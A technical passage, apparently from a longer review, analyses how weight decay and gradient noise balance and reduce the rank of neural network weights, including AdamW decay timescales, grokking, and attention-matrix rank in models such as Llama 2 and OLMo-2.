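
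Cutting the learning rate tenfold, as many schedules do late in training, makes weight decay act ten times more slowly and gradient noise a hundred times more slowly. A momentum of 0.9 speeds them up by the same factors, because each gradient eventually moves the weights ten times as far. This holds as long as the imbalance changes little over the ten or so steps that momentum lasts. With this momentum, decay in the example would need 1,000 steps and noise only 128.

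### The law of balance

Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2025), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, prove the noise part of this result in continuous time and call it the law of balance. For two single weights it is

d(u² − w²)/dt = −(η/S) × v × (u² − w²).

One SGD step takes η units of time, so the imbalance shrinks by a fraction η²v/S per step, as above. An L2 penalty of γ(u² + w²) adds 4γ to the decay rate per unit of time, which equals 2λ because γ = λ/2.

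Ziyin and colleagues write in their 2024 paper on noise equilibrium that the time to reach equilibrium is proportional to the noise strength. This must be a slip. In their equation, the rate is proportional to the noise strength, so the time is inversely proportional to it. They also describe the approach as slower when the noise is weak, in the same paragraph as the slip.

Under the law, the imbalance shrinks smoothly even though u and w each move randomly. A noisy gradient moves u in proportion to w, and w in proportion to u, which keeps u² − w² constant to first order. But the curve of constant u² − w² bends and the step is straight, so the step always ends slightly closer to balance. Random changes of equal size to both weights do not have this property. When Ziyin, Li and Ueda simulated the unit, plain gradient descent conserved the imbalance and SGD took it to zero, but gradient descent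 with added Gaussian noise made it wander further and further.

When u and w are vectors, such as the outgoing and incoming weights of a ReLU neuron, the law becomes

d(‖u‖² − ‖w‖²)/dt = −(η/S) × (uᵀC₁u − wᵀC₂w),

where the matrices C₁ and C₂ measure the gradient noise on each side. The movement stops when the two terms are equal, which can happen at very unequal sizes. For instance, if the eigenvalues of both matrices lie between 1 and 100, the theorem only guarantees that the ratio of the squared norms ends up between 1/100 and 100. In a ReLU network with 200 hidden neurons, the two noise terms became equal during training, while the norms of the two layers became only roughly equal.

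The earlier paper directly compares SGD with weight decay in two-layer linear networks. Full-batch training with decay always produced equal norms, while SGD did so only when the inputs varied equally in every direction. Adding a small decay of 0.0001 to SGD barely changed the solution it reached.

Ziyin, Li and Ueda emphasise that noise of any strength eventually takes SGD to a different solution from gradient descent, which is true only because they take the limit of infinite training time. Halving the noise doubles the time needed, and a run that stops before then leaves the weights unbalanced.

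The noise may also disappear, as it does when a classifier fits every training example. The 2024 paper argues that this does not happen in large language models, because there is far more text than a model can fit exactly. Noise should therefore last throughout pretraining. But language models usually train with AdamW, and the law of balance doesn't apply to it.

### Why the noise formula fails for AdamW

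The law depends on the gradient on u being g times w and the gradient on w being g times u. AdamW removes the factors w and u when it divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size. If both weights are positive and the running estimates are accurate, u and w move by the same amount at each step:

u′ = (1 − ηλ)u − ηr and w′ = (1 − ηλ)w − ηr,

where r is g divided by its typical size. Subtracting gives u′ − w′ = (1 − ηλ)(u − w). The gradient has dropped out completely, and its noise with it, so only decay can balance the unit.

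This is an idealised calculation from the AdamW update rule, not a published theorem, but it agrees with Marcotte and colleagues' numerical finding that a simplified Adam conserves only |u| − |w|. If the unit starts with u = 4 and w = 1, and the data keep the product uw at 4, the weights are about 3.40 and 1.18 after 0.3 decay times. After eight decay times, both are within 0.001 of 2. The batch size does not affect either result.

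Real weights are vectors and matrices, and AdamW rescales every entry separately, so the terms that cancelled under SGD no longer cancel. The gradient itself can then push the imbalance in either direction, at a speed proportional to η instead of η². AdamW appears to have no formula as general as the law of balance, so it is unknown how fast noise balances a language model.

Decay is much easier to analyze. With both AdamW and SGD, each step multiplies every decayed weight by 1 − ηλ before adding the gradient-based update.

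### Decay times in published training runs

The number of decay times in a run, N, is the sum of ηλ over all its steps, which accounts for changes in the learning rate. Decay alone would multiply a weight by e⁻ᴺ, leaving 37% of it after one decay time, 10% after 2.3, and 0.1% after 6.9.

The schedule matters because the learning rate is at its peak for only a small part of most runs. A cosine schedule that ends at 10% of the peak rate averages 55% of the peak. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) lists these settings for OLMo-1B, an open language model: a peak rate of 0.0004, a weight decay of 0.1, and batches of 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens. Training on two trillion tokens takes 477,000 such batches, so N, the number of decay times, is 477,000 × 0.1 × 0.0004 × 0.55, or 10.5.

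For SGD with a momentum of 0.9, N must be multiplied by ten because the decay term passes through the momentum. AdamW applies decay outside the momentum, so N needs no correction.

The table applies this arithmetic to published settings. The small language model is from *DepthBench* (September 2026), a test of how well deeper models use their layers. The two CIFAR recipes are from *Weighted Residuals for Very Deep Networks* (2016), which follows the original ResNet schedule, and *Principled Approximation Methods for Efficient and Scalable Deep Learning* (2025), which also gives the ImageNet recipe. GPT-3's schedule is from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Llama 2 and Llama 3 are Meta's open-weight models of 2023 and 2024, and the Llama 3 figure assumes the usual λ of 0.1.

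| Run | Peak η | λ | Steps | N | N with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 residual network | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 64,000 | 0.34 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR, 200 passes | 0.1 | 0.0005 | 78,000 | 1.4 | 14 |
| ImageNet, 100 passes | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 500,000 | 1.7 | 17 |
| Chen and colleagues' VGG-16 | 0.1 | 0.0005 | 100,000 | 5 | 50 |
| Chen and colleagues' ResNet-18 | 0.02 | 0.0005 | 1,000,000 | 10 | 100 |
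| *DepthBench*, 400M parameters | 0.0005 to 0.005 | 0.1 | 7,600 | 0.2 to 2.1 | – |
| GPT-3, 175B | 0.00006 | 0.1 | about 100,000 | 0.3 | – |
| OLMo-1B, first 200B tokens | 0.0004 | 0.1 | 48,000 | 1.9 | – |
| Llama 3 405B | 0.00008 | 0.1 | 1,200,000 | 5 | – |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0003 | 0.1 | about 480,000 | 8 | – |
| OLMo-1B, full 2T tokens | 0.0004 | 0.1 | 477,000 | 10.5 | – |

All the language models have the same λ, but N varies by a factor of 50, so knowing that a model was trained with a weight decay of 0.1 tells us very little about how much decay it has had. GPT-3 had a low learning rate and relatively few steps, so decay alone could not have removed any of its neurons. If any disappeared, the gradient must have been the main cause.

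With momentum included, all the image classifiers except the CIFAR-10 residual network had more decay than any of the language models. The VGG-16 and ResNet-18 runs in which Chen and colleagues found duplicate neurons had 50 and 100 decay times, so those neurons are weaker evidence about language models. The ordinary 200-pass CIFAR recipe had 14 decay times, and the full OLMo-1B run had 10.5, the most of any language model in the table.

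Larger models get less decay per step because they use lower learning rates. *Scaling Optimal LR Across Token Horizons* (2024) follows the GPT-3 recipe with λ = 0.1 at every size. Its base learning rate is 0.0006 for a model with 125 million parameters and 0.00012 for one with 6.7 billion. At those rates, one decay time is 17,000 steps in the small model and 83,000 in the large one.

Longer training makes up for this. *Olmo 3* (2025) pretrained its 32-billion-parameter model on 5.5 trillion tokens in batches of about 8.4 million, or roughly 656,000 steps. At λ = 0.1, each 0.0001 of average learning rate over that many steps would add 6.6 decay times. Recent models that train on trillions of tokens can easily have N well above 5.

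N can also differ between parts of the same model. Olmo 3 applies no weight decay to its embeddings, the vectors that represent input tokens, so their N is zero. Fine-tuning may add almost nothing to N. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* uses a weight decay of 0.0000001 and learning rates of at most 0.0001 for fine-tuning, so one decay time is at least 100 billion steps.

### The AdamW timescale

Developers choose these settings to get a low loss, and simplifying the network is usually not the aim. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*, give an explanation of what decay does for the loss that involves neither symmetry nor sparsity. They rewrite the AdamW update as

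new weight = (1 − ηλ) × old weight + ηλ × q,

where q is −1/λ times the rescaled gradient. This is the formula for an exponential moving average. The current weights are an average of past values of q, in which an update from t steps ago counts in proportion to e^(−ηλt). The decay time, 1/(ηλ), is therefore also roughly the number of recent steps that the average covers. If it is too short, the weights depend on too little data. If it is too long, they still contain outdated updates from early in training, along with much of their random starting values.

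Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Power Lines* that the weights are not strictly a moving average, because the gradient depends on the current weights, while the inputs to a true moving average don't depend on the average itself. They still find it useful to treat the weights this way because doing so predicts the results of experiments. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) supports this. It measures how well a finished model does on the data from each point in its training, and finds that the AdamW timescale affects the resulting curve far more than the timescales of the optimizer's two running averages of gradients.

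Wang and Aitchison expected the best timescale to stay constant when measured in passes over the dataset. They trained ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer for 100 passes on ImageNet subsets of between 80 and about 1,280 images per class, at many values of λ. The best λ fell sharply as the dataset grew, while the best timescale in passes changed little. A 124-million-parameter GPT showed the same pattern when trained for about four passes on a quarter, half or all of a text dataset. In these experiments, the best λ was therefore lower for longer runs, while the best N stayed roughly the same. *Hyperparameter Transfer in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) later used the same rule to transfer weight decay from small graph networks to larger ones.

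Single-pass training turned out to be different. Bergsma and colleagues trained about 400 language models with between 111 million and 3.3 billion parameters. They measured the timescale as a fraction of the run:

τ = B/(ηλD),

where B is the batch size in tokens, D is the total number of training tokens and η is the peak learning rate. The value of τ with the lowest loss followed a power law in tokens per parameter (TPP):

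best τ = 1.084 × TPP^(−0.527).

Models trained on more data per parameter do best when they average over a smaller fraction of that data. Training the same model on ten times as much data makes the best averaging window about three times longer in tokens, so the run contains 3.4 times as many windows.

Their learning rate rises during the first 10% of training and then falls in a straight line to zero, so it averages half its peak and N is 0.5/τ. At the best τ, the law implies:

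| Tokens per parameter | Best τ | N | Left of a weight after decay alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.22 | 2.2 | 11% |
| 140 | 0.080 | 6.2 | 0.2% |
| 1,280 | 0.025 | 20 | 2 billionths |

At 20 TPP, decay would leave an unsupported weight just above the 10% cutoff that Chen and colleagues used to count a neuron as vanished, and at 140 TPP the weight would be far below it. Llama 2 7B trained on nearly 300 tokens per parameter. For that ratio, the law gives an N of about 10 under Llama 2's own schedule, and the actual value was 8.

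The power law fits well, accounting for 97.5% of the variation in the fitted points. It also predicted the best τ for larger runs that Bergsma and colleagues had left out of the fit, including one that used a thousand times as much computation as a small run in the fit. But they used only one dataset, one learning-rate schedule and one context length, and at 1,280 TPP they tuned λ for only one batch size.

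The loss is also not very sensitive to λ. For a model with 111 million parameters at 200 TPP, tuning λ lowered the loss only from 2.810 to 2.805. Two developers could therefore choose quite different values of N and get models with nearly equal loss. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) trained models at 20 and 140 TPP with several values of λ, and the value that gave the lowest pretraining loss was 0.1 in some cases and higher in others.

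Training on repeated data needs much stronger decay. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) tuned λ and the learning rate together and found that the best λ rose with the number of passes, reaching 1.6, or 16 times the usual value, for a model with 30 million parameters. This makes sense if decay helps prevent memorisation, which is a much bigger danger when a model sees the same text many times.

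### Grokking: 40 decay times on one small dataset

The clearest example of decay simplifying a transformer comes from training of this kind, with a small dataset repeated very many times. In grokking, a network fits its training data early but gets new examples right only much later. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out in detail how this happens in a one-layer transformer that learns to add numbers modulo 113.

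They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, using AdamW with η = 0.001 and λ = 1. Each of the 40,000 steps used all the training data, so there was no gradient noise. The run lasted N = 40 decay times.

The network had memorised the training sums by about step 1,400 (1.4 decay times). It then gradually built a general method, which represents numbers as sine and cosine waves and combines them with trigonometric identities. In the final clean-up, between about steps 9,400 and 14,000 (about 9 to 14 decay times), the memorised solution disappeared, the sum of squared weights fell sharply, and the network began to get new sums right. GPT-3's entire pretraining lasted less than 1.4 decay times.

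The result was simpler in that the matrix that turns the activity of the 512 hidden neurons into answers had an effective rank of about 10, although its shape would allow 113. The ten directions were a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies. The rank was low because many neurons shared a frequency and did similar work, even though few neurons had dropped out of use.

Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay, which suggests that decay caused the clean-up. Other networks can do it without decay, however:

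- Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, obtained grokking in a two-layer network with plain gradient descent and no regularisation.
- Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, found it on a regression problem, also without decay. They attribute the delay to a network that at first barely changes its internal features and only later learns useful ones.
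- Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found that rounding errors in the final layer can stop training before an undecayed network generalises. With a more stable version of that layer, it grokked.

Late generalisation therefore does not prove that weight decay has simplified a network. The evidence has to come from the network's rank and weights, as it did for modular addition.

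We should also not expect the same from a language model that reaches N = 40. In the modular addition task, two solutions fit the training data equally well, and the general one needs smaller weights, so decay can remove the other without raising the training loss. A model that sees each text about once has much less opportunity to memorise it, and most of what it learns will reduce its loss on later text, so the gradient opposes decay.

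### Why a large N is not enough

Under AdamW, even a very weak signal can keep a weight from decaying to zero. In Wang and Aitchison's formula, a weight settles at the average of q, which is the average rescaled gradient divided by λ. Suppose a gradient's average is only 0.2% of its typical size, so it is nearly all noise. With λ = 0.1, the weight still settles at 0.002/0.1 = 0.02, which is the standard deviation of the starting weights in *DepthBench*. An N of 40 would not make the weight smaller, since it would already have settled.

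Noise alone can also keep weights away from zero. If the gradient has no average direction, AdamW still takes random steps of typical size η, while decay pulls the weight back toward zero. These effects balance when the weight's standard deviation is √(η/(2λ)). At Llama 2's peak learning rate of 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, that is 0.039, about twice the size of the starting weights in *DepthBench*. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth lowers the balance point to 0.012, but it also slows decay tenfold, so the weights may not reach that level before training ends. This estimate again follows from the update rule and treats successive gradients as independent.

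The same reasoning suggests that AdamW weakens one of the traps described earlier. Under SGD, a neuron close to zero gets small gradients and therefore small random updates, which lets noise shrink it further. AdamW divides out the size of the gradients, so the random updates stay large until the gradients become as small as ε, a constant added to avoid dividing by zero. *DepthBench* sets ε to 10⁻⁸ and OLMo-1B sets it to 10⁻⁵, so a neuron close to zero may recover more easily in *DepthBench*.

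AdamW doesn't keep duplicate neurons apart in this way. Two near-copies that are both in use have large and nearly equal gradients, and AdamW divides both by nearly the same number. The difference between their updates therefore still shrinks as they become more alike, just as it does under SGD. A similar argument applies to a fading direction of a matrix if it is spread over many entries that other directions also use. If this is right, AdamW should produce merged neurons and low-rank matrices more readily than deleted neurons. Ramachandran and Sra measured a modest tendency for pairs of neurons to merge in a small AdamW transformer, which fits this prediction but doesn't test the part about deletion.

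Collapse is therefore possible but not certain when N is large. Decay alone cannot cause it when N is small, though other mechanisms still could. At N = 8, Llama 2 7B trained long enough for decay to balance its weights and remove directions that the data did not support. The number of such directions depends on the data and can be measured only from the trained matrices.

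## The rank of attention matrices

Attention layers are a good place to look for such directions, because each attention head contains two matrix products and weight decay can lower the rank of a product. In 2024, Kobayashi and colleagues found that the usual decay of 0.1 noticeably lowers the rank of both products in a small language model. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurement on larger models and found nearly full rank at the same setting. With ten times as much decay, the rank of one product fell by about half, while the rank of the other hardly changed.

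### Two products in every head

In each attention head, the query matrix Q turns the current token's vector x into a query, Qᵀx. The key matrix K turns another token's vector y into a key, Kᵀy. Up to a constant, the score that decides how much attention y gets is the dot product of the two:

score = (Qᵀx)·(Kᵀy) = xᵀ(QKᵀ)y.

The scores therefore depend on Q and K only through the product QKᵀ. Each singular value of this product is the strength of one comparison between a feature of the current token and a feature of the other token. When a singular value is zero, that comparison no longer affects the scores.

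The value matrix V then extracts information from the tokens with high scores, and the output matrix O adds it to the current token's vector. V and O affect the head's output only through their product OVᵀ, and each singular value of this product measures how strongly the head copies one feature.

Both products have low rank even without weight decay, because the size of the attention head limits it. In Kobayashi and colleagues' language model, a token's vector has 756 entries but a query has only 64, so QKᵀ is a 756-by-756 matrix with a rank of at most 64. In OLMo-2-1B, one of the models in the later study, the limit is 128 out of 2,048. "Nearly full rank" must therefore mean close to this limit.

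The product of two random matrices with the dimensions of an OLMo-2-1B head is also close to that limit, with a pseudo-rank of about 0.93 over the 128 singular values that can be nonzero. A trained head with a similar pseudo-rank has singular values about as even as they were before training.

### Why decay on two factors favours low rank

For single numbers, the reason is a line of algebra:

½(u² + w²) = |uw| + ½(|u| − |w|)².

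The L2 penalty is λ times the left-hand side, so it is the sum of a penalty on the size of the product and a penalty on the imbalance. Balancing removes the second and leaves the penalty on the absolute value of the product, which favours sparse solutions.

For matrices, the corresponding statement is

½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) ≥ ‖ABᵀ‖\*,

where ‖ABᵀ‖\* is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. The two sides are equal when AᵀA = BᵀB. Statisticians have long used this inequality to fill in missing entries of matrices that they expect to have low rank. Kobayashi and colleagues prove two results about how it affects training, for any differentiable loss that depends on A and B through their product.

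The first concerns where training can settle. Let G be minus the gradient of the loss with respect to the product. Training with an L2 penalty stops only where

λA = GB and λB = GᵀA.

Multiplying the first equation by Aᵀ gives λAᵀA = AᵀGB. Transposing the second and multiplying by B gives λBᵀB = AᵀGB. The right-hand sides are the same, so AᵀA = BᵀB and the factors are balanced. Kobayashi and colleagues also prove that the local minima are the same as those of the loss plus λ times the nuclear norm, among matrices within the rank limit.

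The second result is that, under gradient flow, the imbalance AᵀA − BᵀB shrinks in proportion to e^(−2λt), and the difference between the L2 penalty and the nuclear norm also vanishes exponentially as long as the weights stay bounded. The pressure toward low rank therefore begins well before training converges. This matters for language models because developers usually stop training them while the loss is still falling.

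Kobayashi and colleagues illustrate the effect with two 5-by-5 matrices whose product should have singular values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. With the loss ½‖ABᵀ − D‖² for a target matrix D, the solutions are:

| Target | Two factors, λ = 0.1 | Two factors, λ = 0.4 | One matrix, λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.57 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.43 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.29 |
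| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Rank | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Pseudo-rank | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

With two factors, each singular value of the product shrinks by λ, as in the earlier result for linear networks, while a single matrix keeps its full rank. At λ = 0.1, the pseudo-rank of the two-factor solution falls to 0.8, although the product still has rank five.

These are the end points, and reaching them can take a long time. Once the factors are balanced, a singular value σ of the product changes at the rate

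dσ/dt = 2σ(g − λ),

where g is the pull of the data on that direction. The direction grows if g is above λ and shrinks if it is below, but the factor 2σ slows both as σ gets small. At λ = 0.4, the direction with a target of 0.2 eventually shrinks to about 37% in each decay time. The direction with a target of 0.4 is exactly at the threshold, so it shrinks only in inverse proportion to time.

A nuclear-norm penalty on a single matrix has the same threshold without this slowdown. In *Spectral Weight Decay*, Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026) built an optimizer that approximates this penalty by subtracting a fixed amount from every singular value at each step. They used it to train a LLaMA-type model with 257 million parameters. At a strength of 0.7, this direct pressure on the singular values made the average effective rank of the weight matrices 2.17 times lower than without decay,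 while raising the validation loss by only 1.1%.

### What carries over to AdamW

Both theorems assume an L2 penalty, and the second also assumes gradient flow. Kobayashi and colleagues extend the argument to noisy training with momentum and decoupled weight decay, where the imbalance shrinks exponentially until it is about as small as the noise allows. Their model omits the division by gradient size that distinguishes AdamW.

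For AdamW itself, they show only where training would end if it converged fully. If the decay λ times each weight is far below 1, that end point matches the one for an L2 penalty of strength ελ, where ε is the small constant that prevents division by zero. Their language model uses ε = 10⁻⁸, so a decay of 0.1 corresponds to a penalty of 10⁻⁹. A penalty this weak would remove only directions with almost no support from the data, so this calculation can't explain a visible drop in rank.

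Gradient noise offers a better explanation. The gradient on a random batch never vanishes, so AdamW keeps dividing by its typical size, s, which is usually much larger than ε. A weight then settles where λs times the weight balances its average gradient, as it would under an L2 penalty of strength λs. If s is 10⁻⁵, the penalty is 10⁻⁶, a thousand times stronger than without noise. Since s barely changes when one direction of a matrix shrinks, the threshold still holds approximately. This calculation is heuristic and makes the idealised assumption that s is the same for every entry.

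Noise may also make the threshold less sharp. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) studies a whole distribution of query and key weights instead of a single minimum, with a Gaussian prior, the probabilistic counterpart of an L2 penalty. The resulting penalty on the product of these weights acts like the nuclear norm for large singular values, but like ordinary L2 decay near zero. If noisy training resembles this distribution, decay should shrink weak directions without removing them.

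Kobayashi and colleagues' smallest experiment supports the general idea under AdamW. They trained a two-layer, attention-only transformer to remember which tokens had appeared together, and randomised 5% of the answers to add noise. With weight decay, the imbalance between the value and output matrices approached zero, and stronger decay made this happen faster. The rank of their product also fell as decay increased.

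### Lower rank in a 125-million-parameter model

In their main experiment, Kobayashi and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter language model with the GPT-3 recipe on 10 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text. They varied the decay on the attention weights and held it fixed elsewhere. In the layers they plotted, stronger decay lowered the pseudo-rank of both products, which was clearly lower at λ = 0.1 than at zero. They found the same pattern when they averaged over all layers and heads of a Vision Transformer trained on ImageNet.

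The run without decay is an important control because training can favour low rank even at λ = 0. *Phase Transitions in Attention* cites earlier work on one-layer attention in which gradient flow implicitly minimised the nuclear norm of the query-key product simply because the query and key matrices were separate. Comparing runs that differ only in attention decay isolates its additional effect.

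Kobayashi and colleagues also varied the decay on the feed-forward weights and measured perplexity on held-out text, where lower is better. These are nine of their 25 combinations:

| Feed-forward λ | Attention λ = 0 | Attention λ = 0.1 | Attention λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 11.92 | 12.02 |
| 0.1 | 11.72 | 11.67 | 11.70 |
| 0.25 | 11.63 | 11.52 | 11.58 |

With attention decay at 0.1, raising feed-forward decay from 0 to 0.25 lowers perplexity by 0.40. Changing attention decay lowers it by at most 0.11. The standard errors are between 0.01 and 0.05. Most of the benefit of weight decay in this model therefore came from the feed-forward layers, where a ReLU separates the two matrices, so the theorem about products doesn't apply.

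According to the abstract, low-rank attention can damage language models, but the damage measured here is slight. Raising weight decay on attention from 0.1 to 0.25 increases perplexity by 0.03 to 0.12, or at most about 1%. Of the values tried for attention, 0.1 worked best, so some pressure toward low rank may have helped.

### Balanced weights in Llama 2

Kobayashi and colleagues examined the published weights of Llama 2 7B and a pretrained Vision Transformer, rather than retraining large models, for signs of the same rank-reducing effect of weight decay. In both models, matching columns of the query and key matrices had nearly equal norms, as did those of the value and output matrices. Across all heads of Llama 2, the nuclear norm of each pair's product nearly equalled ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²), where A and B are the two matrices in the pair. They interpret these results as evidence that weight decay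 had this effect on both models.

However, random weights pass the same tests. Llama 2 7B represents each token as a vector of 4,096 entries, and its attention heads have size 128. If Q and K are independent draws from the same distribution, the squared norms of matching columns typically differ by only about 3%. Different columns are nearly perpendicular, so QᵀQ and KᵀK are almost the same matrix. The nuclear norm of QKᵀ is therefore within 1% of ½(‖Q‖² + ‖K‖²) before training.

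Training without decay can preserve this balance. Marcotte and colleagues proved that QᵀQ − KᵀK stays constant under gradient flow, so a small difference stays small, and it shrinks relative to the matrices if both grow. AdamW doesn't obey this law exactly, and decay may have corrected some drift. But we would expect balanced queries and keys with or without decay, so their balance is weak evidence of what decay did.

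The value and output matrices could provide a better test, because many recipes start them at different sizes. In Kobayashi and colleagues' language model, the output matrix starts about seven times smaller than the value matrix, so their squared norms differ by a factor of 48. If Llama 2 started similarly, something must have evened out the sizes of the two matrices during training. Weight decay could have done this, but so could AdamW's updates, which change the entries of both matrices by similar amounts and so make their sizes more alike as they grow.

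Balance also doesn't show whether the penalty was strong enough to lower the rank despite the pressure to fit the data. Testing that requires measuring the rank and comparing it across different amounts of weight decay.

### Near-full rank in larger models

Han and colleagues made this comparison in language models with up to 4 billion parameters. They trained models with the Llama-2 architecture on FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational web pages, and OLMo-2-1B models on the OLMo project's data mixture. Most runs used 20 tokens per parameter, and one set of OLMo-2 runs used 140. Within each set, they changed only the weight decay. They used the same definition of pseudo-rank as Kobayashi and colleagues.

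Experiments on OLMo-2-1B at 20 tokens per parameter confirmed that more weight decay lowers the rank of both the query-key and value-output products. At the default weight decay of λ = 0.1, both products were still nearly full rank. At λ = 1.0, the rank of the query-key product was about half as high, while the value-output product was still close to full rank.

The two products differed even more clearly in the Llama-2 models. The rank of the value-output product stayed nearly constant up to λ = 1.0, then collapsed at higher values, where the model's performance also dropped sharply.

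Han and colleagues also measured the released OLMo-2-1B, which its developers had trained on far more data with a weight decay of 0.1. Its attention matrices were also nearly full rank. The low rank that Kobayashi and colleagues found at the default setting is therefore not a general property of language models, and longer training does not reliably produce it.

### Strong decay helps fine-tuning

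Rank was a secondary question for Han and colleagues. Their main interest was plasticity, the ability of a pretrained model to learn new tasks. They fine-tuned their models on six sets of reasoning problems and compared the λ that gave the lowest pretraining loss with the one that gave the best average performance after fine-tuning:

| Model | TPP | Best λ for pretraining loss | Best λ after fine-tuning |
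|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4B | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In every case, the best weight decay (λ) after fine-tuning was above the default of 0.1. For the 4B model and OLMo-2-1B at 20 tokens per parameter, the best value was 1.0, the highest tested, so the true optimum may be higher. The benefit of higher weight decay also held with different pretraining learning rates and changes to several fine-tuning settings.

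At 140 TPP, the two goals conflict. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.3 increased the pretraining loss from 2.609 to 2.621 but improved performance after fine-tuning. At λ = 1.0, the loss was 2.706, but the model still did better after fine-tuning than the one trained at λ = 0.1. Before fine-tuning, its average accuracy on five standard benchmarks was 56%, compared with 61% at λ = 0.1.

Han and colleagues suggest that a lower-rank query-key product may help by keeping the model from fitting noise in the pretraining data. They found two other changes that could explain the benefit. With more weight decay, a linear classifier could extract the topic and sentiment of a text more accurately from the model's internal vectors, and the difference between training and validation loss was smaller. They describe all three explanations as correlational.

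The rank explanation is hard to separate from the others because Han and colleagues changed the decay on attention and feed-forward weights together. Feed-forward decay had the larger effect on perplexity in the earlier table, and it could also have the larger effect on plasticity. Pretraining with strong decay only on the query and key matrices would test the rank explanation directly.

### Why the two studies may differ

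The models in the two studies differ in many ways at once. The table gives the differences most likely to matter, with the number of decay times calculated from the published settings:

| | 125M model | OLMo-2-1B | Llama-2 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Kobayashi and colleagues | Han and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
| Tokens per parameter | 80 | 20 or 140 | 20 |
| Peak learning rate | 0.001 | 0.0004 | 0.00015 to 0.00025 |
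| Decay times at λ = 0.1 | 5.6 | 0.3 or 3 to 4 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Positions | Added to the tokens | Rotary | Rotary |
| Normalised queries and keys | No | Yes | No |
| Heads that share keys and values | None | None | Groups of eight |

Neither study changed these differences one at a time, so the explanations that follow are untested.

The amount of decay is the most obvious possible explanation. At λ = 0.1, the 125-million-parameter model trained for almost 20 times as many decay times as OLMo-2-1B at 20 TPP. Raising λ to 1.0 gave OLMo-2-1B about three decay times, and its query-key rank halved. The 140-TPP run at λ = 0.1 had a similar amount of decay and also ended with lower rank than the 20-TPP run at the same λ.

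But the released OLMo-2-1B does not fit this pattern, because its attention matrices are nearly full rank. It trained on about 144 times as much data as the 20-TPP models, which would be roughly 45 decay times at the same batch size and learning rates. The additional data may have strengthened the support for weak directions enough that weight decay no longer removed them.

Han and colleagues suspect the learning-rate schedule instead. In the 140-TPP runs, the learning rate stayed at its peak for most of training and then fell to zero, whereas in the 20-TPP runs and the released model it fell gradually along a cosine curve. Training the same model on the same data with both schedules would separate the effect of the schedule from the effect of more data.

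Model size and training text may matter too. The 125-million-parameter model is a quarter the size of the smallest model in the later study, and the Pile is a different mixture from either of the newer datasets. Theory doesn't predict whether a small model would have fewer well-supported directions in each head or need all the directions it has.

#### Rotary positions

In an attention head with rotary position encoding, the score depends on QRKᵀ, where R rotates pairs of entries by angles that depend on the distance between the two tokens. *A Mixture-Gated Theory of Anisotropic Representation Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) points out that no single query-key matrix describes such a head. The product QKᵀ gives the score only at a distance of zero, when a token attends to itself.

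The nuclear-norm theorem requires a loss that depends on Q and K only through QKᵀ, so it no longer applies directly. According to *GaugeQuant* (2026), some symmetry remains, because one can still rotate each pair of entries within its own plane and rescale it. Under these changes, the smallest L2 penalty for a pair is λ times the product of the norm of its query columns and the norm of its key columns. This suggests that decay favours switching off whole pairs, each of which corresponds to one rotation frequency. A head of size 128 has 64 pairs. Counting the active ones might reveal an effect that pseudo-rank measures poorly, but neither study did so.

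This complication does not affect the value and output matrices. *Same Function, Different Gradients* explains that their rescaling does not depend on how a model encodes positions, because they act after the head computes its attention weights. *GaugeQuant* likewise finds that they keep the full set of rotations. The original theorem therefore still applies to their product in current models.

#### Normalised queries and keys

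OLMo-2 also normalises its queries and keys, dividing each by its overall size before comparing them. Multiplying Q by any positive number then leaves the output unchanged, even if K stays the same. The same is true of K, so scaling either matrix down does not simplify the model's function.

*Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (Li, 2026) analyzes weight decay when the loss doesn't depend on the size of a matrix. In that case, the gradient is always at right angles to the matrix, while decay points straight toward zero. Under gradient flow, decay therefore shrinks the matrix without directly changing the relative sizes of its singular values. It can still change them indirectly, because the same gradient step turns a smaller matrix by a larger angle.

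Li tested this on a two-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 97, measuring the stable rank of the query and key matrices (the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value). With ordinary weight decay, the stable rank stayed at about 25. With a decay that acts like a nuclear-norm penalty, it fell from about 35 to about 3 within 500 steps. These are preliminary results on one small task, but they fit the calculation.

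Normalisation could therefore explain why a decay of 0.1 had so little effect on the query-key rank of OLMo-2-1B. It doesn't explain why a decay of 1.0 halved that rank, unless the indirect effect is strong. It also can't explain the nearly full rank of the value-output product, because OLMo-2 does not normalise values.

#### Shared keys and values

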